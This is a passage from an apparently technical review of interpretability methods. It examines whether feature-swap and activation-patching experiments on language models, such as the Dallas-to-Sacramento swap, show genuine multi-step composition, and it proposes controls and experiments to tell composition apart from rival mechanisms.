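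On antonyms, swapping the directions never worked, but copying the whole vector worked for 80% of pairs, so the vector contained the relevant information but the directions did not capture it.

Zahedi and colleagues also tested only questions that the model answered correctly. To check for bias from choosing the best layer, they chose it on a random half of the pairs and scored the other half. Over 20 random splits, the hit rates changed by at most 5 percentage points. The successful swaps were small, moving the vector by 1% to 5% of its length. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, which is much easier to interpret than a failure that produces program code. On two-hop questions like the Dallas one, swapping the state or country at the city's token could redirect the answer 92% to 98% of the time.

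The highest success rate a feature swap can be expected to reach also depends on the layer. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country containing a given city. When they copied in the whole vector at the city's last token from a prompt about a city in another country, the answer changed to that country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts at layers 4 to 12, in 58% at layer 20 and in none at layer 24. No feature swap confined to that token at layer 24 could therefore be expected to work, however accurate the circuit diagram. Copying from another city in the *same* country left the answer unchanged in 99% of prompts, so the copying itself did little damage. The researchers chose the layers and positions from a pilot experiment before running the main one.

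A hit rate is hard to interpret when the model can't answer the prompts. If it can't answer the donor prompt, a failed swap isn't evidence about whether the features represent the donor. *The Key Handoff* (2026) therefore includes a model in its swap tests only if it answers at least 60% of the donor and base prompts correctly. It excluded Granite-H, which correctly answered 53% and 58% of donor prompts on two wordings and at most 46% of base prompts.

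### A protocol for testing a swap

1. Run the model on every prompt without intervening, and keep only the pairs for which it answers both prompts correctly. Report how many pairs this removes.
2. Fix the groups, the token positions and the rules for scoring a hit. Score the first complete answer separately from a mention later in the output.
3. Divide the entities into two halves, and choose the parts, layers and strength on one half only. With 50 states, this gives 600 pairs for tuning and 600 for testing. The remaining 1,250 pairs mix the halves and should be left out, since a donor group used in tuning would otherwise reappear in the test.
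4. Use one choice of parts and one strength for every test pair. If the final result takes the best of several attempts for each pair, report the single-attempt rate beside it.
5. Draw random features that are active on the relevant prompt. Match their number, their layers and the length of the vectors they remove and add. Give them as many attempts and strengths as the real groups.
6. Test the labels by shuffling them among features of similar influence. As a further check that needs no new runs, score each swap against the answers for all the other donors. A California swap should produce Sacramento far more often than it produces Atlanta.
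7. Copy the whole donor vector at the same layers and positions to find the ceiling, and copy one from a prompt with the same intermediate result to measure the damage from copying.
8. State whether each strength replaces the original contribution or is added to it, and give the length of the resulting edit. Plot the hit rate at every strength tried, including zero for the suppressed group, together with the KL divergence.
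9. Divide the failures into runs that kept the old answer, runs that gave another answer of the right kind and runs that produced nonsense. Report hit rates for each base and donor entity, and calculate the uncertainty by resampling entities instead of pairs.

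## Other mechanisms that would pass the same swap test

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California" on the Dallas prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered Sacramento with 97% probability. Good controls can rule out luck and general damage to the model, but they can't show that the model looked up the capital of a state it had identified, because at least four other mechanisms would also produce Sacramento.

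### The added features promote the answer directly

The "California" features may raise Sacramento's logit by themselves, because text about California's government often mentions Sacramento. The swap would then work even if the prompt didn't ask for a capital.

High strengths make this explanation more plausible. Suppose the features add only 0.4 to Sacramento's logit at their donor activation, which is too little to matter. If the effect is proportional to strength, they add 0.8 at the +2 used on Haiku, 4 at the +10 that Hanna and colleagues used on Gemma-2 2B, and 8 at Birardi and Paulo's default of 20.

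In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) criticise an extreme case, an experiment that learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as a direction that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This experiment tests only whether the model matches an algorithm that returns the donor prompt's answer. Any model that answers the donor prompt correctly matches that algorithm, so a successful swap gives no evidence about the steps in between.

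One of the Haiku ablations is evidence against this explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "say a capital", the "Texas" features stayed active, but the model answered Texas instead of Austin. "Texas" at its normal strength therefore doesn't seem to produce Austin without "say a capital". The same is probably true of "California" and Sacramento, although the swap used "California" at twice its donor activation.

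### State and "capital" add up without a lookup

Each part may simply raise the scores of the words associated with it. In a toy model of this, "Texas" adds 3 to Austin and Houston, "California" adds 3 to Sacramento and Los Angeles, and "capital" adds 3 to every capital.

| | Austin | Houston | Sacramento | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" + "capital" | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "California" + "capital" | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

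The swap changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento, even though the model represents only that Sacramento is a capital and that it is related to California, not that it is California's capital.

With all 50 state capitals included, Sacramento's score of 6 gives it a probability of only 29%, because the other 49 capitals each score 3. But a high probability wouldn't rule out addition, because Sacramento would reach 89% if every contribution were 6 instead of 3.

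The toy model also accounts for much of what happened in the ablations. Without a state, all the capitals tie in the toy model, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "Dallas", Haiku divided its probability mainly between Albany and Sacramento. Without "capital", the words associated with Texas tie in the toy model. Haiku answered "Texas" when "capital" was suppressed, which fits if the "Texas" features also promote the state's own name.

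This is still composition by a minimal definition, since the model combines two separately represented parts and replacing one changes the answer as the rule predicts. Texas is also an intermediate result between Dallas and Austin. But the toy model can differ from a lookup when a word is associated with both parts for unrelated reasons. For the state of Washington, a lookup would give Olympia, while the toy model could give Olympia and "Washington" the same score, because "Washington" is both the state's name and the name of the national capital.

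The Dallas graph doesn't show which mechanism the model uses, because the inputs drawn as arrows into a feature are always summed. In the earlier example with invented numbers, "say Austin" received 2 from "Texas", 1.5 from "say a capital" and −0.5 from everything else. If its threshold is 2, neither group can activate it alone, so it detects the combination and works like an entry in a lookup table. If its threshold is 0.5, either group is enough, and the feature mostly passes on a sum.

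Haiku's "say Austin" features fell to about a fifth of their original activation when the researchers suppressed either group. The higher threshold would explain this drop, but so would the lower one, because the researchers suppressed the groups at a strength of −2. In the example, that would change the "Texas" input from 2 to −4, switching off "say Austin" at either threshold.

### A shortcut normally does much of the work

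Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. Suppose this shortcut adds 5 to Austin's logit and the route through Texas adds 2. If a researcher zeroes "Texas" and adds "California" at its activation from the donor prompt, Austin's logit still gets 5 from the shortcut and Sacramento's gets 2, so the model still answers Austin.

Now suppose the researcher sets "Texas" to −2 times its original activation and "California" to 2 times its donor activation. If the effects stay proportional, the state route contributes −4 to Austin and 4 to Sacramento. Austin's total is then 1 and Sacramento's is 4, so the swap succeeds.

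The model does use the route through the state in this example, but that route supplies only 2 of the 7 logits on a normal run. The swap shows that the model *can* reach an answer through the state, but it makes the route look much more important than it normally is. The swap strength needed to change the answer gives some indication of the route's normal importance, but a swap may also need a high strength because the feature groups are incomplete.

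### The intervention opens an idle pathway

Fourth, the swap may work through a part of the model that does nothing on normal prompts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units and returns its input unchanged.

| Unit | Value for input *x* | Weight on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
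| 3 | *x* | 1 |

Only unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but can't affect the output, and unit 2 can affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the donor input is 5, so the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying unit 3 from the donor gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. But a researcher might instead patch along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, which is roughly (0.71, 0.71, 0). Patching along a direction replaces the base vector's extent in that direction with the donor's:

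patched vector = base vector + (donor's extent − base's extent) × direction

The donor vector's component along this direction is 3.54 and the base vector's is 0.71. The difference is 2.83, so the patch adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (2, 2, 0). The patched vector is (3, 2, 1), and the output is (0 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 5. This is also the predicted answer, but the change in output comes entirely from unit 2, which is never active on a normal run. The donor and base differ in unit 1, and patching along this direction used that difference to change unit 2, which affects the output. Patching either unit alone would not have changed the output.

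Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing between Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching it changes the model's answer in a chosen way. The direction was meant to represent which name came first. In one MLP layer, patching the learned direction in the neurons' activations reduced the correct name's lead over the other name by 46.7%, but patching all of the layer's neurons increased it by 8%.

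The researchers then removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. This should have made little difference to a genuine representation, but the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The layer turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in the neuron space can't affect anything later in the model.

A direction learned in the residual stream passed the same kind of test. Its effect was 140.7%, and still 127.5% after the researchers removed the part that the name-copying heads ignore. Distributed alignment search can therefore find real representations as well as misleading ones.

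### Is it really an illusion?

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and think these results show how networks arrange their representations. They argue that unit 3 in the toy network would also fail the test. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights map to zero. Patching with only the first part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

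This calculation leaves the shortened direction with a length below 1. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full output of 5, so unit 3 passes. But the misleading direction also passes after rescaling, because the part of it that the weights use points the same way. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and fails along with unit 3, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network either way.

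Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden units can make the misleading direction take the role of unit 3. They argue that this doesn't validate the result in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream.

The two groups also disagree about whether the GPT-2 effect is large enough to matter. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half of the lead. Both points are reasonable. A 4.2% success rate would not have convinced anyone that the layer stores the order of the names, but the 46.7%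 drop in the lead shows that a direction can appear to matter when the layer as a whole doesn't.

### Leaving the normal range

A swap can also activate an idle pathway without any learned direction, if it produces an activation that the model never produces itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods move activations away from their normal distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. The researchers also point out that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by as much as 15.

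In the researchers' example, a network with three hidden units assigns an input to class A if the units' total activation is positive. Normal members of class A activate the first or second unit, and members of class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one member of class B changes its input vector from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now assigns it to class A, as predicted. But the first two units stay at zero, and the positive total comes from the third, which has an activation of 0.5 and which no normal input of either class activates. When the researchers moved the edited vector back into the range of class A, the third unit switched off and the network no longer assigned the input to class A.

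Using natural strengths reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model's activations always lie within 5 units of a central point, which we take as the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (5, 0) and the second from (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is about 7.1 units away and therefore outside the normal range, even though each coordinate is normal by itself. A feature swap combines parts in the same way when it puts "California" into a vector that still represents Dallas.

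Grant and colleagues call a departure from the normal range of activations harmless if later layers ignore it or if it doesn't affect the claim the researcher is making. An unusual activation doesn't undermine the claim that the model *can* produce Sacramento when "California" is active, but it may undermine a claim about how the model normally finds capitals. Grant and colleagues also warn that an edit can look safe in one context and change the answer in another, so one prompt is not enough to show that a departure was harmless.

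Adding a training penalty that keeps edited activations close to normal ones reduced the problem for learned directions. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small penalties reduced the departure from normal activations without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, directions that caused smaller departures also worked better on classes left out of training.

### What a swap tests, according to causal abstraction

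Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it as a common framework for many interpretability methods, including activation patching and sparse autoencoders. For the Dallas prompt, the algorithm could have two steps:

1. state = the state containing the city
2. answer = the capital of that state

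The researcher proposes a mapping from the variable "state" to some part of the model, such as the "Texas" and "California" features. The test is an *interchange intervention*, which sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input. In the algorithm, running on Dallas and taking "state" from Oakland gives Sacramento. The algorithm matches the model if the corresponding swap in the model gives the same answer, and if this holds for every pair of inputs:

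model's answer after the swap = algorithm's answer after the swap

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of pairs for which this holds. It is the hit rate over all the pairs an algorithm covers.

Described this way, the swap can't distinguish addition from a lookup. Both mechanisms have a variable for the state, and both give Sacramento when that variable changes to California, so the two-step algorithm matches both. To distinguish them, we need a more detailed algorithm that has the question as a second variable, and predictions for questions where the two mechanisms give different answers.

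*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) restricts interchange interventions to values that actual inputs produce. Setting "Texas" to −2 times its activation is therefore not an interchange intervention. In the shortcut example, a proper interchange intervention would leave the answer at Austin, so the two-step algorithm would fail this stricter test.

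The result also depends on which mappings the researcher allows. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where each pair's relation is either "same" or "different". The natural algorithm judges each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't match these intermediate results to any sets of neurons, but they could find them after rotating the layer's vector space, because the results were spread over many neurons. Allowing rotations seems reasonable in this case, but it leaves open which other mappings to allow.

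### Unrestricted mappings can match almost anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the mapping, almost any algorithm matches almost any network. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
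- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the proof works because an activation identifies the input that produced it. A sufficiently complicated mapping can recover both inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output an activation that makes the network produce that answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

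The researchers also trained separate neural networks to serve as such mappings. On the task of choosing between two names, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. An algorithm can therefore match a model perfectly on this test even when the model can't do the task.

Two findings make this result less damaging. The mappings worked on new sentences but failed on sentences with names absent from training, so testing on new names would have revealed this failure. As the model learned the task, the accuracy of rotations, a much simpler kind of mapping, also followed the model's ability more closely. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument for simple mappings. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that such questions are best explored through generalisation and prediction.

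Simple mappings can also pass the test for a mechanism the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained mappings that rotate the activation and then apply a further linear change to two dimensions. They used one to make Pythia-1B choose between singular and plural verbs according to whether the subject was a man or a woman. English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one. The mapping had linked a direction that distinguishes the subjects' gender to one that controls the verb.

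A second case is more worrying because the proposed algorithm is plausible. In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to more than 9, so a 1 carries into the tens column. Swapping in this "carry" variable from a sum without a carry should change 91 to 81. A rotation alone couldn't find the variable in Llama-3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible mapping could. The researchers then removed the two dimensions that the mapping used. The model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model seems to hardly depend on them, although other parts of it may have compensated.

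The learned dimensions also looked different from those of a genuine feature. One direction separated the two kinds of sum, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer. But for subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated the prompts could also change the output.

Learned directions can also exaggerate an effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found that patching a learned direction often moves the output further than copying the entire activation. It also proves that the effects of perpendicular parts of the activation approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Training the direction to match the whole activation's effect, instead of rewarding larger effects, removed most of the excess. An effect larger than the whole activation's is therefore not evidence of a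 cleaner representation.

### Which objections reach features fixed in advance

The theorem about unrestricted mappings doesn't apply to the Haiku swap. Nobody trained the dictionary to make swaps succeed, and Lindsey and colleagues chose their feature groups before intervening. And because each feature adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number, the swap has no complicated mapping that could calculate the answer.

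The problem with learned directions applies only partly to transcoder features, because they write to the output of an MLP layer, not to the neurons inside it, where three-quarters of the dimensions may have no effect. Makelov and colleagues found that at least one later part of the model reads every direction in the residual stream they tested, and they consider patching there less prone to the illusion. A feature's decoder vector also approximates something the model adds when the feature is active, so it is unlikely to point mainly in a direction that has no effect.

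The risk remains because a feature has one vector for detecting an input and another for affecting later layers, and the model itself may not connect the two. *Parasite Features* raises the possibility that a sparse autoencoder merges unrelated detecting and steering directions into a single feature. This is still speculation, but Olah's toy model showed that transcoders can learn the wrong mechanism.

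The remaining objections still apply when the feature is fixed in advance. The feature can promote Sacramento directly, contribute to a simple sum, or belong to a route that normally has little effect. Swapping it can also push the model outside its normal range, especially at the strengths used in published swaps. Each explanation predicts different results for other questions, strengths or parts of the model, so further experiments can distinguish them.

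Fixing the dictionary also isn't enough if the researcher then tries different groups, layers and strengths until Sacramento appears, because that amounts to fitting a mapping to the result by hand.

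## Experiments that separate composition from its rivals

Replacing "Texas" with "California" changes one part of the computation and tests one new answer. A lookup, a sum of associations and a direct push towards Sacramento would all produce that answer. They would produce different results if the question changed too, or if the city changed but the state stayed fixed, so researchers can design experiments around those cases.

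### Crossing two states with two questions

A researcher can distinguish a lookup from a sum by pairing each of two states with each of two questions and comparing one answer's logit across all four combinations. The table shows Austin's logit for each combination in two toy models.

| Active state and question | Austin's logit if the parts add | Austin's logit if the model looks up the pair |
|---|---|---|
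| Texas, capital | 6 | 6 |
| Texas, largest city | 3 | 0 |
| California, capital | 3 | 0 |
| California, largest city | 0 | 0 |

The additivity contrast combines the four numbers:

contrast = (Texas, capital) − (Texas, largest city) − (California, capital) + (California, largest city)

For the sum, the contrast is 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0, because changing the state moves Austin's logit by 3 whichever question is active. For the lookup, it is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6, because Austin gains nothing from Texas or "capital" unless both are present. A real model might well give values like 6, 2, 1 and 0. The contrast would then be 3, so half of Austin's advantage would depend on Texas and "capital" being present together. The contrast is the interaction from the ablation experiments with its sign reversed, except that the researcher replaces each part instead of removing it.

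Even a perfect hit rate over a full grid of states and questions is consistent with both composition and addition. If "largest city" adds 3 to Houston and 3 to Los Angeles, the additive model gives the right answer for all four combinations of state and question.

A contrast of zero wouldn't refute composition, because adding separately represented parts is a weak form of it. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) proposed additive mechanisms of this kind for ordinary factual recall.

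The contrast has to use logits, because probabilities can show an interaction even when the parts only add, as they did with ablations. In the additive model, the logit contrast is zero, but if the competing tokens keep a combined weight of e⁴, the contrast in Austin's probability is 36 percentage points. Rescaling can also create a false interaction. If the vector is longer when Texas and "capital" are both active, and the model divides that one logit by 1.2, the contrast becomes 5 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −1. Freezing the divisors prevents this. A shift that raises every token's logit equally can also change the contrast without affecting the answer, so the average logit over all tokens should be subtracted. The strengths should stay close to natural ones, because negative steering can also create a false interaction.

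### Changing the country and the relation together

The closest published experiment is in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They applied a sparse autoencoder to the residual stream at each layer of Gemma-2 2B and kept the five most active features at each token. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt. After dropping features active on more than 1% of ordinary tokens, they treated each connected group as a component.

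The main task covered ten countries and three relations: capital, currency and language. For each country and each relation, the researchers hand-picked the component whose removal changed the answer most compositionally. They then zeroed the components for what a question mentioned and amplified others. When the prompt asked for China's capital, zeroing "China" and "capital" and amplifying "Nigeria" and "language" changed the answer from Beijing to English.

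They ran two more tasks, translating 11 English words into Spanish, French or German, and transforming 8 verbs in five ways. In the table, the concept is the country, word or verb.

| Task | Only the concept changed | Only the relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, the two changes barely interfered with each other. Changing the country worked 93% of the time on questions about currency, and changing the relation to currency worked 85% of the time. If the failures were independent, changing both should work 0.93 × 0.85 = 79% of the time, and it actually worked 77% of the time. For language, the same calculation gives 91%, and the actual figure was 93%. Translation into Spanish did worse, working 57% of the time instead of the predicted 74%.

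The additive model would produce these hit rates too, though, and the pattern of successes fits addition fairly well. Capitals, currencies and German words each form a recognisable set, and features for the relation can promote the whole set at once. Synonyms don't form a set, because almost any verb is a synonym of something. When Deng and colleagues tried to change the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense, they never succeeded, but changing it to "first letter" worked 81% of the time. They likewise describe the successful components as promoting words related to a country or to a kind of fact. They suspect that attention heads handle the other relations. If so, the edits failed because they targeted the wrong components, and the study can't show whether Gemma adds or looks up.

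Other results support the components themselves. The test prompts were worded differently from those used to find the features. Intervening on only the most influential feature for each country and relation succeeded less often than intervening on the whole component (75% against 90% when both country and relation were changed). Zeroing one country's or relation's component left accuracy on the other country questions at 100%. But the verb components were much less specific, and zeroing them lowered accuracy on country facts to 73%.

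The intervention also replaced each layer's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which leaves out the error terms. A side experiment on translation used transcoder features, like those in the Dallas graph, and about 27% of attempts succeeded. It isn't clear how much of that gap comes from the type of dictionary and how much from the choice of components.

### Antonyms and synonyms in three languages

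A better test uses a relation that addition can't handle, and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed a test of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues gave it prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". They described the computation as having an operation (antonym), a word to apply it to (small) and a language, and swapped each part separately.

Researchers separately changed the operation, the word and the language in prompts that asked for the opposite of "small" in three languages. To change the operation, they suppressed the antonym features at the end of the prompt and added synonym features from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. The features for saying "large" weakened, while earlier features stayed the same. To change the word, they replaced size features at the token "small" with temperature features from an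 English prompt about "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. To change the language, they replaced a group of early features that detect the text's language, and the answer changed language but kept its meaning.

Addition does not easily explain the result of the operation swap. "Large" is the antonym of one word and the synonym of another, and so is "little". Neither antonym features nor synonym features should therefore favour "large" over "little" in general. If the model only added up the features' associations, swapping the operation should not have changed the top output.

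However, the synonym features may have carried part of the answer, because they came from a prompt asking for a synonym of "small", the same word. They produced the right word in French and Chinese, which rules out features for one English word but not features for the idea of littleness. Two operations, two words and three languages make 12 combinations, and the swaps covered all but the three that would settle this, the synonyms of "hot". Adding both the synonym features and the "hot" features should produce a word like "warm". If it produced a word for "little", the synonym features would have been carrying the answer.

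The attribution graph is of limited help here because it holds fixed where attention heads attend, and part of the antonym features' effect on "large" comes from changing that. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample to their method.

### Changing the city and holding the state fixed

If the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, a researcher should be able to change only the city and watch the rest follow. The "Texas" features should switch off, the "California" features should switch on, and the answer should become Sacramento. The researcher then repeats the swap while holding the state features at their original values. A mediation test like this shows how much of the city's effect passes through the state. Here is an example with invented numbers:

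| Intervention | Sacramento's logit minus Austin's |
|---|---|
| None | −6 |
| Swap the city | 4 |
| Swap the city, with the state features held at their original values | −4 |

Swapping the city moves the difference by 10. With the state features held fixed, the same swap moves it by only 2, so 8 of the 10 depended on the state changing. If the model went straight from cities to capitals, holding the state features fixed would have no effect and the last row would also be 4.

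The remaining 2 may not be a shortcut, because any part of the state's representation that the dictionary missed can still change, and its effect counts as direct. With constrained patching, the layer range for the city swap also has to end before the state features begin, or the swap can't change them.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar split in the arithmetic a model uses to predict years in academic citations. Suppressing the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but its indirect effect, through later features for the sum, was strong enough to change the prediction.

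At first sight, the available figures for US capitals count against composition. If the answer depends on the city through the state, changing the city should often change the answer. But swapping only the city features redirected Gemma-2 2B in 8.3% of pairs, compared with 24.1% for the state features. There was a similar gap on average across the four domains that Birardi and Paulo tested, where swapping only the input worked 4.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the intermediate step and 24.7% for the answer.

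The swaps could fail for several reasons even if the circuit claim is correct. Transcoder features account only for what MLP layers write. The vector for the word "Dallas" enters the residual stream before any of these layers, and no feature swap removes it, so later layers can still derive Texas from the original word. Some of the features labelled with the city may only detect the word, or may become active after the model has computed the state. Some swaps may also fail because the intervention is too strong or the token positions don't match.

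The whole-vector copies in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* support the same conclusion. At least in Qwen2.5-7B, the vector at the city's position in early layers usually determines the answer. The low rate for city features in Gemma is therefore more likely due to incomplete feature groups than to the model ignoring the city.

The hit rate alone can't confirm this, but the state features could. If "Texas" stays active after the city swap, the intervention never reached the intermediate step, so its failure doesn't test composition. If "California" replaces "Texas" and the model still answers Austin, a shortcut from the city becomes much more plausible.

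Related evidence comes from experiments that edit a fact stored in a model's weights and then ask a question that depends on it indirectly. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) checked whether the vector at the intermediate entity's position looked more like the new entity or the old one. For three editing methods, models answered 36–45% of two-step questions correctly when the vector looked like the new entity in most of the relevant layers, and 14–24% of the others. The answer tends to follow the intermediate result, but most questions failed even when that result looked right. The comparison is also observational, so questions that are easier for other reasons could be more likely both to show the new entity and to be answered correctly.

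### Planning a word, and preparing for it

Planning a word ahead also involves an intermediate result, because the planned word can shape the words that come before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The first, *forward planning*, is that an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later than the next token. The second, *backward planning*, is that the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. For example, a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". If ablating an early "Austin" representation stops the model from saying "Austin", the first condition holds. The second probably doesn't, because the model would have said "is" anyway.

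The experiments used five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task used prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The model has to work in two steps, from the description to the noun and then from the noun to its article. The noun is the intermediate result, and it doesn't appear in the prompt.

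The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" on more than 80% of the prompts that needed it. The two smallest models always chose "a". In the attribution graphs, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had been wrong. Neither change had much effect on prompts where the answer was "a", which the models tend to choose by default. Multiplying random features never improved performance, though zeroing them sometimes harmed it.

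A rival explanation is that the "accountant" features directly promote the word "an", since the two often go together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, which leaves only the direct effect. The effects became much smaller, and multiplying the features now hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore passed through later features, probably the ones for saying "a" or "an". The clear result of this mediation test is better evidence for an intermediate step than the ablation alone.

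Rhyming couplets met only one of the two conditions. The researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line by setting them to −3 times their original activation, and added those from another couplet at 7 times theirs. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. Even the largest model produced a proper rhyme only about 60% of the time without intervention, so the 40% rate is substantial and shows that there was forward planning.

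To test for backward planning, they took the second lines written with and without the intervention and removed the last word from each. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme and let it finish both lines. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either one. The intervention had changed the line's wording, but the new wording didn't prepare for the new rhyme any better than the old.

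This sets a higher standard than the "rabbit" experiment on Haiku, in which the model rewrote its line to end in the injected word, because a line can change without leading up to its ending. Applying the same comparison to Haiku's lines would show whether the new wording made the new word more likely. Hanna and Ameisen did find some features in the larger Qwen models for planning a few words ahead, such as one for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". Steering with these features in ordinary prose sometimes produced a whole suitable phrase, more often in larger models, though the results were sensitive to the steering strength.

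### Moving the state into a different question

In the published Dallas swaps, the donor prompt also asked for a capital, so features that carried its finished answer across would have looked like a success. Using a donor prompt with a different question avoids the problem. Suppose the base prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the donor prompt asks for the largest city in the state containing Oakland. The researcher moves only the "California" features, and the possible answers now mean different things:

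| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Sacramento | The features carried the state, and the model combined it with the base prompt's question |
| Los Angeles | The features carried the donor's finished answer, or its question as well as its state |
| Houston | The features carried the donor's question but not its state |
| Austin | The features carried nothing the model used, or the swap was too weak |

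Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) ran a version of this experiment with whole vectors in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*. In one pair of tasks, the model had to find a word's antonym and translate it, into Spanish in the base prompt and into German in the donor prompt. For the base word "bogus", the answer is "auténtico". For the donor word "philosophical", the antonym is "practical" and the answer is "praktisch". Moving only the intermediate word, "practical", into the base prompt should change the answer there to "práctico".

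The researchers took the vector from the place in the donor run where the intermediate word was easiest to read, and copied it into the base run. On average, the base answer fell by 0.95 in the units they used. The predicted answer, the donor's antonym in Spanish, rose by 0.20, but the donor's own answer in German rose by 0.24. The vector carried the intermediate word, but evidently also some of the donor's task or finished answer. If the donor prompt had also asked for Spanish, the researchers could not have separated the two effects. In another pair, which added 10 or 100 to a number and then doubled it, the patch mainly promoted the donor's own answer, so it gave little evidence of a reusable intermediate result.

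The same study suggests that a model may compose on one task but not on a similar-looking one. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested 18 two-step tasks and looked for the intermediate result with the logit lens, a method that converts a vector from the middle of the model into scores for words. When the model translated antonyms into Spanish, the antonym usually appeared as an intermediate result. When it went from a film to its director's year of birth, the director almost never appeared, even on questions the model got right. Across all the examples, 82% showed either a strong sign of the intermediate or almost none. Tasks tended to lack an intermediate when a single fixed shift from the input word's vector to the answer's could roughly solve them (r² = 0.65).

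Their prompts gave only examples of inputs and outputs, without naming the intermediate. The Dallas prompt includes the words "the state", which may make the model more likely to find an intermediate.

But an intermediate result may be present even when a method fails to read it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* tested the logit lens on 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B could answer. When the text stated the right entity, the lens ranked it among its top ten words for 78% of the facts. At the position where the model had to supply the entity for a second step, this fell to 0.1% or less across layers 8 to 26. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with another reading method, but the link with the fixed shift was weaker (r² = 0.30). Some of their "direct" cases may have an intermediate that neither method can read.

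### Testing combinations kept back from the search

A claim about a rule should hold for combinations that weren't used to choose the features. A researcher could test this by finding the features for China on prompts about its capital and currency, and then using them only on questions about its language. Deng and colleagues held out wordings but not combinations, since they generally defined a country's component by what its prompts for all three relations had in common. Using all three relations probably made little difference for China, because its capital and currency prompts gave identical components.

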